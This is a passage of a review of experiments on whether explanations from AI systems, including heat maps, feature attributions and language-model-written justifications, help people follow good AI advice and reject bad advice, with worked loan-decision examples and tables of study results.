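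*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) covers two tasks that used the same kind of explanation, a short rule naming the facts that were enough to determine the model's answer. According to Schemmer and colleagues' review, adding the rule raised accuracy from 70% to 73% when people predicted income, but lowered it from 63.9% to 60% when they predicted reoffending. Each group had 50 people. The intervals for the two effects do not overlap, so chance alone does not explain the difference between them.

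**The model's accuracy advantage over the person.** Advice can change an answer only when the person would otherwise have disagreed with it, so its effect on accuracy depends on who tends to be right in those disagreements. The following figures assume that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

- In Lai and Tan's experiment, people alone were right 51% of the time and the model 87%. The model would be right in about 86% of disagreements, so persuading someone to switch ten times gains about seven correct answers.
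- In the invented loan experiment, officers alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The model would be right in 62% of disagreements, and ten switches gain only two or three correct answers.
- If the person and the model are equally accurate, ten switches gain nothing on average. If the person is better, they do harm.

An explanation that only persuades people to accept a model's answers will seem very helpful in an experiment where the model is more accurate than they are. It will seem useless if they are about as accurate as the model, because then an explanation has to help them tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

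Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged hotel reviews and photographs of birds with help from a model that was 73% accurate on both. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, so they would have done better to follow it every time. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the model, which was better than either the people or the model alone. The same pattern holds across all the studies they collected. Where people were better than the model, the combination beat both by an effect size of 0.46. Where the model was better, the combination did worse than the model alone by 0.54. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to rely on advice. If so, the people best able to use an explanation may be those who already do well without the model.

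An explanation can also teach people something new about the case. Lai and Tan showed some participants the heat map without the model's answer, and these participants were slightly more accurate than people with no help, who scored 51.1%. Lai and Tan attribute the difference to the three practice reviews that everyone saw first. The heat map for a fake practice review had highlighted "my" many times, and one participant reported looking for "My's" and "I's" from then on. That participant had learned a clue about fake reviews, which would not have helped someone who already knew it.

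Carton, Mei and Resnick found no such benefit when they highlighted the words that led a model to class online comments as toxic. Schemmer and colleagues report that people scored 52.5% with AI support alone and between 51.8% and 52.6% with three versions of the highlighting. The highlighting may have added little because readers could already see the insults themselves.

Haag explains the disagreement using cognitive fit theory, which holds that people solve a problem better when the information comes in the form the problem calls for. Otherwise they have to convert it first, which takes effort and can lead to mistakes. For instance, a loan officer who learns the income at which the model would have approved a loan still has to work out what that implies about whether this applicant will repay.

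Research on heat maps is consistent with this. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies, found that they helped less often when the task was about the image than when it was about the AI. A heat map helps people understand the model by showing which part of a scan influenced it, but they still have to judge whether that part shows a tumour. In another experiment in Haag's collection, participants decided whether to invest in borrowers, and feature attributions changed how much weight they gave to each fact about a borrower. Sometimes this made them less accurate than people who had the AI's support without explanations.

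The theory is plausible, but Haag did not measure fit in any of the studies. After a disappointing result, researchers can easily say that the explanation did not suit the task. They could test the theory properly by predicting which explanation suits which task, and then trying each explanation on each task.

People may also need to find out when the model was wrong before its explanations become useful. Berger and colleagues found that explanations had better results in studies that told participants the right answers. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their reanalysis, reports that only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback, and that it made no detectable difference in studies without explanations. This pattern is what one would expect if feedback teaches people how to read an explanation.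 With so few studies, that is a good hypothesis to test in an experiment, but not yet a reason to expect the lender's officers to improve.

### What a pooled average cannot show

The effect at a particular lender could be far from the average, so the lender still has to test its own explanation on its own loans. A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect of a further experiment would probably fall. Schemmer and colleagues put it at −0.59 to 0.74, or from about 6 points worse to 7 points better if scores have a standard deviation of 10. The range is rough because it comes from only nine articles, but it is much wider than the uncertainty about the average.

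The average also does not show who benefits. A gain of one point could mean that everyone improves slightly, or that one officer in five improves by five points and the others not at all. Some officers could even get worse while the average rises. Nor can the average replace trials with doctors or factory workers doing their own jobs.

A standardised difference also depends on how many decisions each person makes, because scores from shorter tests are noisier. Suppose officers' true accuracy has a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A one-point gain in accuracy is then a standardised difference of about 0.09 if each officer judges 30 loans and 0.11 if each judges 100, even though the explanation is equally useful in both cases.

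Total accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. In Carton, Mei and Resnick's experiment, the highlighting tended to make people miss more toxic comments but wrongly flag fewer harmless ones, so the total barely changed. A similar shift towards approving bad loans would be expensive for a lender that loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan, but it would not show up in the accuracy score.

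People can also get the same score while using the advice very differently. Suppose the model is right about 75 loans in 100. An officer who accepts every recommendation gets 75 right but catches none of the model's mistakes. Another officer accepts 60 of the 75 correct recommendations and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones. She also gets 75 right, but she has caught 15 of the model's mistakes and made 15 of her own.

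## Measuring whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice

An explanation can raise people's accuracy while making them worse at catching the model's mistakes. Suppose loan officers can only approve or refuse, so anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. Without explanations, the officers follow 75% of the model's right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 85% of the right ones and 55% of the wrong ones. In this invented example, whether explanations help depends on how often the model is right:

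| Model is right | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 72% | 77% |
| 60% of the time | 69% | 69% |
| 50% of the time | 67.5% | 65% |

If a model is right about 80 of 100 loans, loan officers who see explanations follow 68 of the right recommendations instead of 60, but reject only 9 of the 20 wrong ones instead of 12. Overall, they make five more correct decisions. If the model is right about only 60 loans and officers follow and reject its advice at the same rates as before, explanations add six correct decisions and remove six, so the total doesn't change.

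The officers behave the same way in every row. Explanations make them more willing to accept whatever the model recommends, which helps only if the model is right more than 60% of the time. A lender that measured accuracy with the 80% model would conclude that explanations help. If a recession later made the model much less reliable, the same explanations could cost the lender money.

### Counting both kinds of error

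Overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, and underreliance is the share of right ones that they reject. In the example, explanations raise overreliance from 40% to 55% and cut underreliance from 25% to 15%. Some papers instead report both as shares of all decisions. If the model is wrong about 20 loans in 100 and officers follow it on 11 of those, overreliance is 55% by the first method and 11% by the second, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

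Neither measure shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind. An officer who would have refused the loan anyway still counts as following a recommendation to refuse. When there are two options, people who ignore the advice and guess will still match wrong advice half the time. Partly for this reason, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used mazes with four possible exits, where guessing matches wrong advice only 25% of the time.

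*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues, 2023) defines two ratios based on people's answers before and after they see the advice. For example, a loan officer might first judge 100 loans alone, then see the recommendations and decide again.

- **Relative AI reliance** covers the loans on which she was wrong at first and the model was right. If there are 20 of these and she switches to the model's answer on 12, the ratio is 60%.
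- **Relative self-reliance** covers the loans on which she was right at first and the model was wrong. If there are 10 of these and she keeps her own answer on 7, the ratio is 70%.

The two measures leave out the 70 loans on which she and the model agreed from the start. Someone who always switches to the model's answer scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, so reporting both shows when people accept the model's advice blindly.

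Results on these ratios differ between kinds of explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that feature attributions raised relative AI reliance without lowering relative self-reliance in the experiment by Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was 0.3% to 32.9% higher with explanations that included examples than with feature attributions alone. But relative self-reliance with those explanations was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than with no explanation. The examples led people to give up right answers as well as wrong ones. Both ranges are wide and nearly reach zero, so the size of either effect is very uncertain.

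All of these measures judge a decision by how it turned out. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that this can be unfair. For example, a model might recommend approving two identical loan applications, after which one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, an officer who approved both relied appropriately on the model once and overrelied on it once, though she had no way to tell the applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows either her own judgment or the model's, whichever is more likely to be right given what she can know at the time.

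They also show that good reliance does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose two people sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, and its explanations let them recognise exactly when it is right. Working alone, the first person is right 80% of the time and the second 50%. Both use the advice almost perfectly, but the first reaches 82% accuracy and the second 55%, because when there are many options, a person who rejects a wrong answer must still find the right one.

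### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

In the opening example, officers using the 80% model with explanations were right 77% of the time. Following every recommendation would have given them 80%, which suggests that they followed too few. But they also followed more than half of the wrong recommendations, which suggests that they followed too many. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out the same contradiction in published studies and resolves it by separating how often people follow the advice from how well they choose when to follow it.

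Their reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the model's answer. The rest of the method compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows exactly what it implies. An invented example shows the steps:

1. An officer's first answer differs from the model's on 100 loans. The model is right about 60 of them, so always following it would give 60 correct decisions.
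2. Suppose the files contain enough to settle every case. The ideal decision-maker follows the model 60 times and gets all 100 right.
3. The officer follows it 70 times, on 45 loans where it is right and 25 where it is wrong. She also keeps her own answer on the other 15 loans where the model is wrong, so she gets 60 right.
4. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the model 70 times would choose the 60 loans where it is right plus 10 others, and get 90 right.

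The officer falls 40 short of the ideal. Guo and colleagues call 10 of these reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often. They call the other 30 discrimination loss, which comes from following the model on the wrong loans.

The two problems need different solutions. A manager who sees that the officer follows the model 70% of the time, when 60% would be ideal, might tell her to be more sceptical. If she then follows it 60 times, but the same share of those recommendations are right, she gets 57 loans right, three fewer than before. She needs help telling good recommendations from bad ones.

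Guo and colleagues treat an explanation as something derived from the case and the model's answer. Their ideal decision-maker already uses both perfectly, so an explanation gives it nothing new. An explanation can help a real person only by making existing information easier to use.

The ideal decision-maker's performance is hard to estimate. When every case is a different piece of text, researchers can't use repeated cases to learn how reliable a given clue is. Guo and colleagues mainly used an estimate that treats patterns in the collected answers as certain, which overstates the ideal performance and can inflate the losses. They report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases, supported the same conclusions. The method also assumes that the person ends up with either her own first answer or the model's, so it does not suit tasks such as estimating a price.

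### When the model and the person are equally good

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants were alone, so following it more often would not by itself raise their accuracy. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose the items so that the AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Each condition had about 100 participants, who received feedback after every answer and earned a bonus for accuracy.

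One group worked without the AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the remaining groups also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that favoured the AI's answer, and some also highlighted words that favoured the opposite answer. For the logic questions, the explanations were short arguments adapted from a test-preparation book or written by one of the researchers.

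On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation highlighting words that supported the AI's answer. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but the explanations did not measurably improve their accuracy. The same was true of the other two tasks.

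Although average accuracy barely changed, explaining the AI's answers on the beer reviews and logic questions made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people who saw the explanation did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and that they trusted the AI less after seeing several. The AI was wrong on only eight reviews in each set and seven logic questions, so a few unusual items could have produced either pattern.

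Guo and colleagues reanalysed the answers to the logic questions. People overrelied on the AI in the usual sense, following it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their accuracy only slightly. Simply making them more sceptical would therefore have helped very little. Nearly all of the avoidable loss in accuracy came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

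### When people can see inside the model

Loan officers might catch more mistakes if they could see the whole model instead of an explanation of one output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. The model calculated each price as a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about the apartment. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the resulting price. The apartments and the model's prices were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

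The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to one of these four versions or to no model. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model followed theirs. They would have been more accurate if they had accepted their model's prices.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. Participants who could see the model's weights, including the $350,000, corrected this price less than participants who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. The invented apartment had no true price, so the researchers could not measure people's errors on it.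 But on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights made larger errors than people who did not.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about the model, then revised their estimates after seeing the model's. Seeing the weights no longer made people worse at correcting the unusual prices. The researchers measured influence by weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the model's estimate divided by the distance between the person's first estimate and the model's. Someone who starts at $600,000, sees a model price of $1,000,000 and settles on $700,000 has a weight of advice of 0.25. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between people who saw the weights of the two-fact model and people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model.

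A pilot for this experiment showed a problem with any measure that relies on first answers. Participants gave a first estimate, saw the model's price and then moved on to the next apartment. Those who could see the model's two weights soon gave first estimates close to prices they had not yet seen, apparently because they had learned the weights and were applying them. A first answer shows a person's unaided judgement only if they give it before learning how the model works. The same applies to the first answers used in the ratios of Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues.

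Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartments. In their fourth experiment, half of 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved people's estimates, and among those who saw it, showing the weights made no significant difference. Among those who saw no warning, showing the weights again led people to correct the model less. This supports the idea that the extra numbers overloaded people, though the warning may also have worked by telling them where to expect a mistake.

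### Four accounts of why people miss mistakes

People may barely read an explanation, take its presence as a sign that the system is competent, and accept the recommendation. The comments that Bansal and colleagues collected fit this account. In a sample of 409 participants, 138 mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 said they used them to read faster.

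However, people can pay attention and still miss mistakes. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 participants think aloud while using an AI's predictions to classify people's incomes and biographies. Most had experience with machine learning. Thinking aloud presumably made them read more carefully than usual, yet feature attributions still led them to follow wrong predictions. The study is weak evidence because it was so small, but it suggests that more attention alone would not be enough to catch mistakes.

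Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, so they have no reason to check an explanation if that takes as long as doing the task themselves. In their first experiment, 340 people tried to find the true exit from mazes of three sizes with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the recommended exit, and others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

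The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but not in the small or medium ones. The researchers had expected an effect in the medium mazes too. In follow-up experiments, explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more, and people overrelied less when a correct answer earned them more money. Another 76 people put a higher monetary value on the explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to understand.

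These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance even when nothing forces people to think. But every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong, such as a path that ran through a wall. A feature attribution for a bad loan gives no such proof.

How much people already trust a system may also affect whether they check its answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who used the evidence behind an AI's answer reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Participants may have looked at the evidence because they were already sceptical, so the correlation does not show that looking at evidence makes people more sceptical.

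Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's recommendation. A path through a maze does this, because tracing it is much quicker than finding it. A sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia saying where Einstein was born does too. Highlighted praise in a film review does not, because the review may end by calling the film terrible. On this view, it hardly matters for a single decision whether the explanation is faithful to how the AI reached its answer. An argument the AI invented afterwards is still useful if the person can check it.

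An explanation can also let people check only part of an AI's answer. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the exit it chose may still be right. For loans, no explanation can prove that an applicant will repay, though it may reveal a factual mistake, such as a payment listed as missed that the applicant actually made. Even then, the recommendation may be right for other reasons, so the loan officer has to reassess the case.

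To support their view, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, the person and AI together always outperformed the better of the two working alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they performed equally well without explanations. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known. Five successes are also few, and in many of the failures the AI was so much more accurate than people that they had little to add.

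**People's own intuitions.** To notice that a model has reasoned badly, a person needs some idea of what good reasoning looks like. Chen and colleagues found that participants overrode the AI because they already had a strong view of the right answer, thought the AI had used the wrong features, or recognised a type of case it handles badly.

In the same study, some explanations showed two similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. These reduced overreliance, and people using them did better than either they or the AI did alone. If the AI had got a similar case wrong, participants had a reason to doubt its current prediction. They could also form their own view from the cases without working through the model's reasoning. However, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* found that examples made people abandon more right answers,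 so they are not a dependable solution.

### Evidence that would separate them

The four accounts overlap, and most experiments change several things at once. A highlighted path in a large maze is quick to check, conclusive and easy to understand without special knowledge, so its success is consistent with all four accounts.

Fok and Weld describe a different maze task that could help test whether effort or verification matters more. The AI says which of three exits is closest to the start. Highlighting the route to that exit shows nothing about the other two, while highlighting the shortest routes to all three would let people check the recommendation. Researchers could show people the recommendation alone, with the single route, or with all three routes, and offer some people in each group a small bonus for accuracy and others a large one. If lack of effort is the main obstacle, the large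 bonus should make even the single route useful. If verification matters most, the single route should add almost nothing with either bonus, and the three routes should help even when the bonus is small.

To test the role of intuition, researchers would have to change what people know. In the apartment task, they could teach half of the participants that a third bathroom adds little value to a one-bedroom apartment, then show the model's weights to some people in each half. If the explanation works by prompting people to use what they know, seeing the weights should help only those who received the lesson to correct the model. Recording where people look and for how long would show whether those who missed the mistake had read the weights.

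### Remedies and their costs

Attempts to help people follow good advice and reject bad advice have had mixed success. Raees and Papangelis classified the effects as positive in seven of the studies they reviewed, negative in five, and absent or unclear in six.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing, which means interrupting quick acceptance of advice so that people reason for themselves. Their designs made people answer first or wait before they received help. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but that people also followed less of the right advice. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

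The invented loan example shows why this can backfire. Suppose cognitive forcing cancelled the effect of explanations, so that officers again followed 75% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones. Overreliance would fall from 55% to 40%, but accuracy with the model that is right 80% of the time would fall from 77% to 72%. Officers would also spend longer on each loan.

Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation may mainly change how often people follow it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and those who saw the recommendation at once. In the reanalysis, people who answered first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow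 it.

**Drawing attention to doubtful cases.** The warning about unusual apartments improved people's estimates and took little extra time, but the researchers knew in advance which apartments were unusual. A lender would need a second model to find such cases, and that model would also make mistakes. Bansal and colleagues instead used the AI's confidence to identify doubtful cases. When confidence was low, their adaptive explanation also gave reasons for the alternative answer. People then agreed less with doubtful recommendations, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. The method could not help with mistakes that the AI made confidently, and people who doubted a recommendation did not necessarily know the right answer.

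**Showing only part of the explanation.** A partial explanation can leave some of the work to the person or make a flaw easier to see. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed one for a maze task that ended the highlighted path at the wall the AI had crossed, to make the mistake stand out. Fok and Weld expect that showing 90% of a correct path could also help, because finishing the path takes much less effort than solving the maze, but they did not test this. In a loan decision, a partial attribution could just as easily hide the fact that would have made the officer suspicious.

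**Splitting the advice by type of input.** Some models combine several kinds of information, such as photographs and written specifications. Showing people a separate recommendation based on each kind could alert them to conflicts. Mishra and colleagues tested this with 240 people, who judged whether the asking prices of used cars in Germany were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with an overall recommendation from GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. Half also saw one verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the specifications. Half of each group received written explanations.

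| Shown with the overall recommendation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

People with both additions were 5 percentage points more accurate than people with neither, but they were hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed right advice about 13 points more often than wrong advice, compared with about 12 points for people with neither addition. As in the loan example, the gain in accuracy depended on how often the model was right. If the model had been right only half the time and people had followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the experiment, accuracy would have been about 56% with or without the additions. In the experiment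 itself, everyone would have been more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation.

Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6% and did not detectably change how often they caught mistakes. The separate verdicts had a similar effect on how often people followed correct advice, but reduced the share of mistakes they caught from 41.9% to 35.8%.

The harm came from cases in which the verdicts agreed, where showing them reduced the share of mistakes that people caught from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, people caught about 46% of mistakes whether or not they saw the verdicts.

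In a working system, conflict between photographs and specifications might predict errors. The experiment does not show whether people would learn to use such a signal, because participants never found out which answers were right. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict implies about the model's reliability. That would avoid false reassurance, but someone would first have to check that the model is wrong more often when its inputs disagree.

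## Testing explanations written by language models

SHAP divides up the output that a model produced, whereas a language model can write reasons for any output. It could justify refusing the invented loan applicant by citing her missed payment, or approving her by citing her eight years at one address, and both facts would be true.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested ChatGPT's explanations of right and wrong answers with 308 people. For each of 12 obscure factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, they asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. ChatGPT received each answer before it wrote the reasons, so the reasons cannot have led to the answer. Participants rated how well each response justified its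 answer. Among responses with an explanation but no sources, those giving right answers averaged 5.52 out of 7 and those giving wrong answers 5.51.

A test of written explanations therefore has more to control than a test of heat maps. Researchers need to vary:

- whether the answer is right;
- how hard the text tries to persuade;
- how long it is, because people may mistake length for knowledge;
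- whether it cites evidence, and whether people can read that evidence on the spot;
- how sure the model sounds, and whether it is right more often when it sounds surer.

No experiment described here varies all five.

### Persuasion and length

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that making explanations more persuasive had surprisingly little effect. The 320 participants predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. For each task, one group saw only these, while three other groups also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each of the eight groups had 40 people, who made 20 decisions each and learned after every one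 whether they had been right.

Before the study, the researchers registered the hypothesis that more persuasive explanations would raise reliance and lower accuracy. They detected no difference in accuracy between the styles, or between any style and the prediction alone. Reliance did rise, but only the neutral explanations increased it significantly compared with the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off.

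GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases, so following it more often should have raised accuracy a little. Accuracy did not rise, and an exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The experiment could also have missed a small effect. With 80 people per style across the two tasks, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.44 standard deviations, nearly five times the average benefit Haag found for explanations in general.

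The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. The text appeared word by word, and the researchers started timing only when it was complete, so the actual delay was longer than the one they measured.

Length has a clearer effect, at least on confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model had answered each of 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions correctly. For 179 of them, the researchers varied the length of the response. The shortest responses, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", gave no explanation and had a median of 9 words. Short explanations had about 24 to 34 words and long ones 64 to 115, depending on the model.

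People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare statements, and most confident in answers with long explanations. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often a person had given the right answer the higher confidence estimate. Guessing would give 50%. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, and the analysis found moderate evidence that there was no real difference between the two.

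### Saying how sure the model is

The models' explanations left out useful information about which answers were likely to be right. A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give, but users normally don't see these probabilities. In the same pairwise comparison, the probabilities ranked the right answer higher about 75% to 78% of the time, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so about 59% to 60% of the time.

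Stating the model's uncertainty in words can close part of this gap. Participants were least confident when the response began "I am not sure", more confident when it began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues varied this wording regardless of how sure the model was, then analyzed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. No group saw matched wording throughout, so this improvement is simulated from a subset of the answers.

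People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, even in the matched cases. Most participants did not know the subjects. Across these experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that the model is unsure is useful to a loan officer only if she can act on it, such as by asking the applicant for a payslip or passing the file to a colleague.

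### Sources and evidence

Kim and colleagues also tested whether links to sources help. Each participant answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right on half of them. Theta gave its answers alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both an explanation and links. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy over the questions Theta got right and those it got wrong.

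| Shown with Theta's answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations led people to follow Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources led people to follow more right answers and more wrong ones. People followed wrong answers at high rates partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed the more likely one.

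People clicked on a source link in only about a quarter of the cases that offered any, and 189 of the 308 never clicked at all. Several said that having links made an answer more credible. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right only 37% of the time, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. People who had links and did not click were right 24% of the time, but those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

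Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims to assess, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict of true or false and stated how certain it was. Its verdicts were right for half of the claims. Participants could click to read two documents the AI had drawn on without leaving the page. One group got explanations of the verdict, another got explanations of why the AI was more or less certain, and a control group got only a restatement of the verdict and certainty. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

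This time 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants named the evidence as a basis for 68% of their decisions and the explanation for 52%, but the group given explanations of uncertainty used the two about equally.

Neither kind of explanation detectably changed how often people accepted the verdict. The three groups accepted between 71% and 76% of right verdicts and between 32% and 39% of wrong ones. The explanations did replace some reading. In the control group, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations.

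Everyone in the experiment had the evidence, so it shows that people used the documents but not whether the documents improved their decisions. (The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints the experiment, which is the source of the link between low trust and checking described earlier.) A pilot may be more revealing. Its participants had to say whether each claim was true, with no time limit, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues then changed the question and added the time limit to draw attention back to the AI. People may not need an AI's account of evidence that is short and easy to read.

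### Reasoning on display

Some language models show their working in steps that a reader can inspect, and the layout of those steps might affect whether people find a mistake. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six formats on 50 people recruited in university classes. The problems involved arithmetic, logic or facts from several documents. GPT-5 had solved all of them correctly in every format, and the researchers then planted a single mistake in some of the solutions. Participants had to say which step, if any, was wrong.

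| Format | False alarms on correct solutions | Planted mistakes located | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 11 |
| One of five attempts, chosen by majority vote | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0 |
| A plan, then its execution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 13 |
| A series of smaller questions | 20.8% | 90.5% | 11 |
| A general template applied to the problem | 17.4% | 52.2% | 7 |

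The other five people had no preference. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people raised the fewest false alarms and located the most mistakes. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats even though a simpler one helps them more.

Each error rate rests on roughly 25 judgements, too few to support most of these findings. The lowest and highest false-alarm rates are consistent with 2 in 26 and 5 in 24, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in four. The plan received only two more votes than step-by-step reasoning. People most often named the series of smaller questions as the best format for locating a mistake, and they were nearly right, since it came second on that measure.

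The gap between locating 95.5% of mistakes and 57.1% is harder to explain by chance, but the comparison is uneven. On the factual problems, the researchers planted mistakes only in the last two formats in the table. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats, so a correct solution in one could reveal the mistake in another. A fairer test would show each participant each problem in only one format.

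### Where written explanations worked best

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result in favour of written explanations in *The Persuasion Paradox*, which they revised in August 2026 and retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. One experiment used visual puzzles, in which people had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes, and another used logic questions from the American law school admission test. Each group had 20 university students, who answered ten items and earned money for each correct answer.

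| Support | Visual puzzles correct | Logic questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | not tested |
| AI's answer | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Answer and heat map | 55.0% | not tested |
| Answer and expert's explanation | not tested | 55.5% |
| Answer and a probability for every option | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| (AI alone) | 60.0% | 60.0% |

On the logic questions, people who read the language model's explanations followed 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. People who saw only the answer followed 62.5% and corrected 27.5%. The explanations improved both figures, so they did more than make people agree with the model. People who read them also did better than the AI alone. The experiment cannot quite establish complementary performance because no group worked unaided, but the gain of 24 points over the answer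 alone is far larger than Haag's average.

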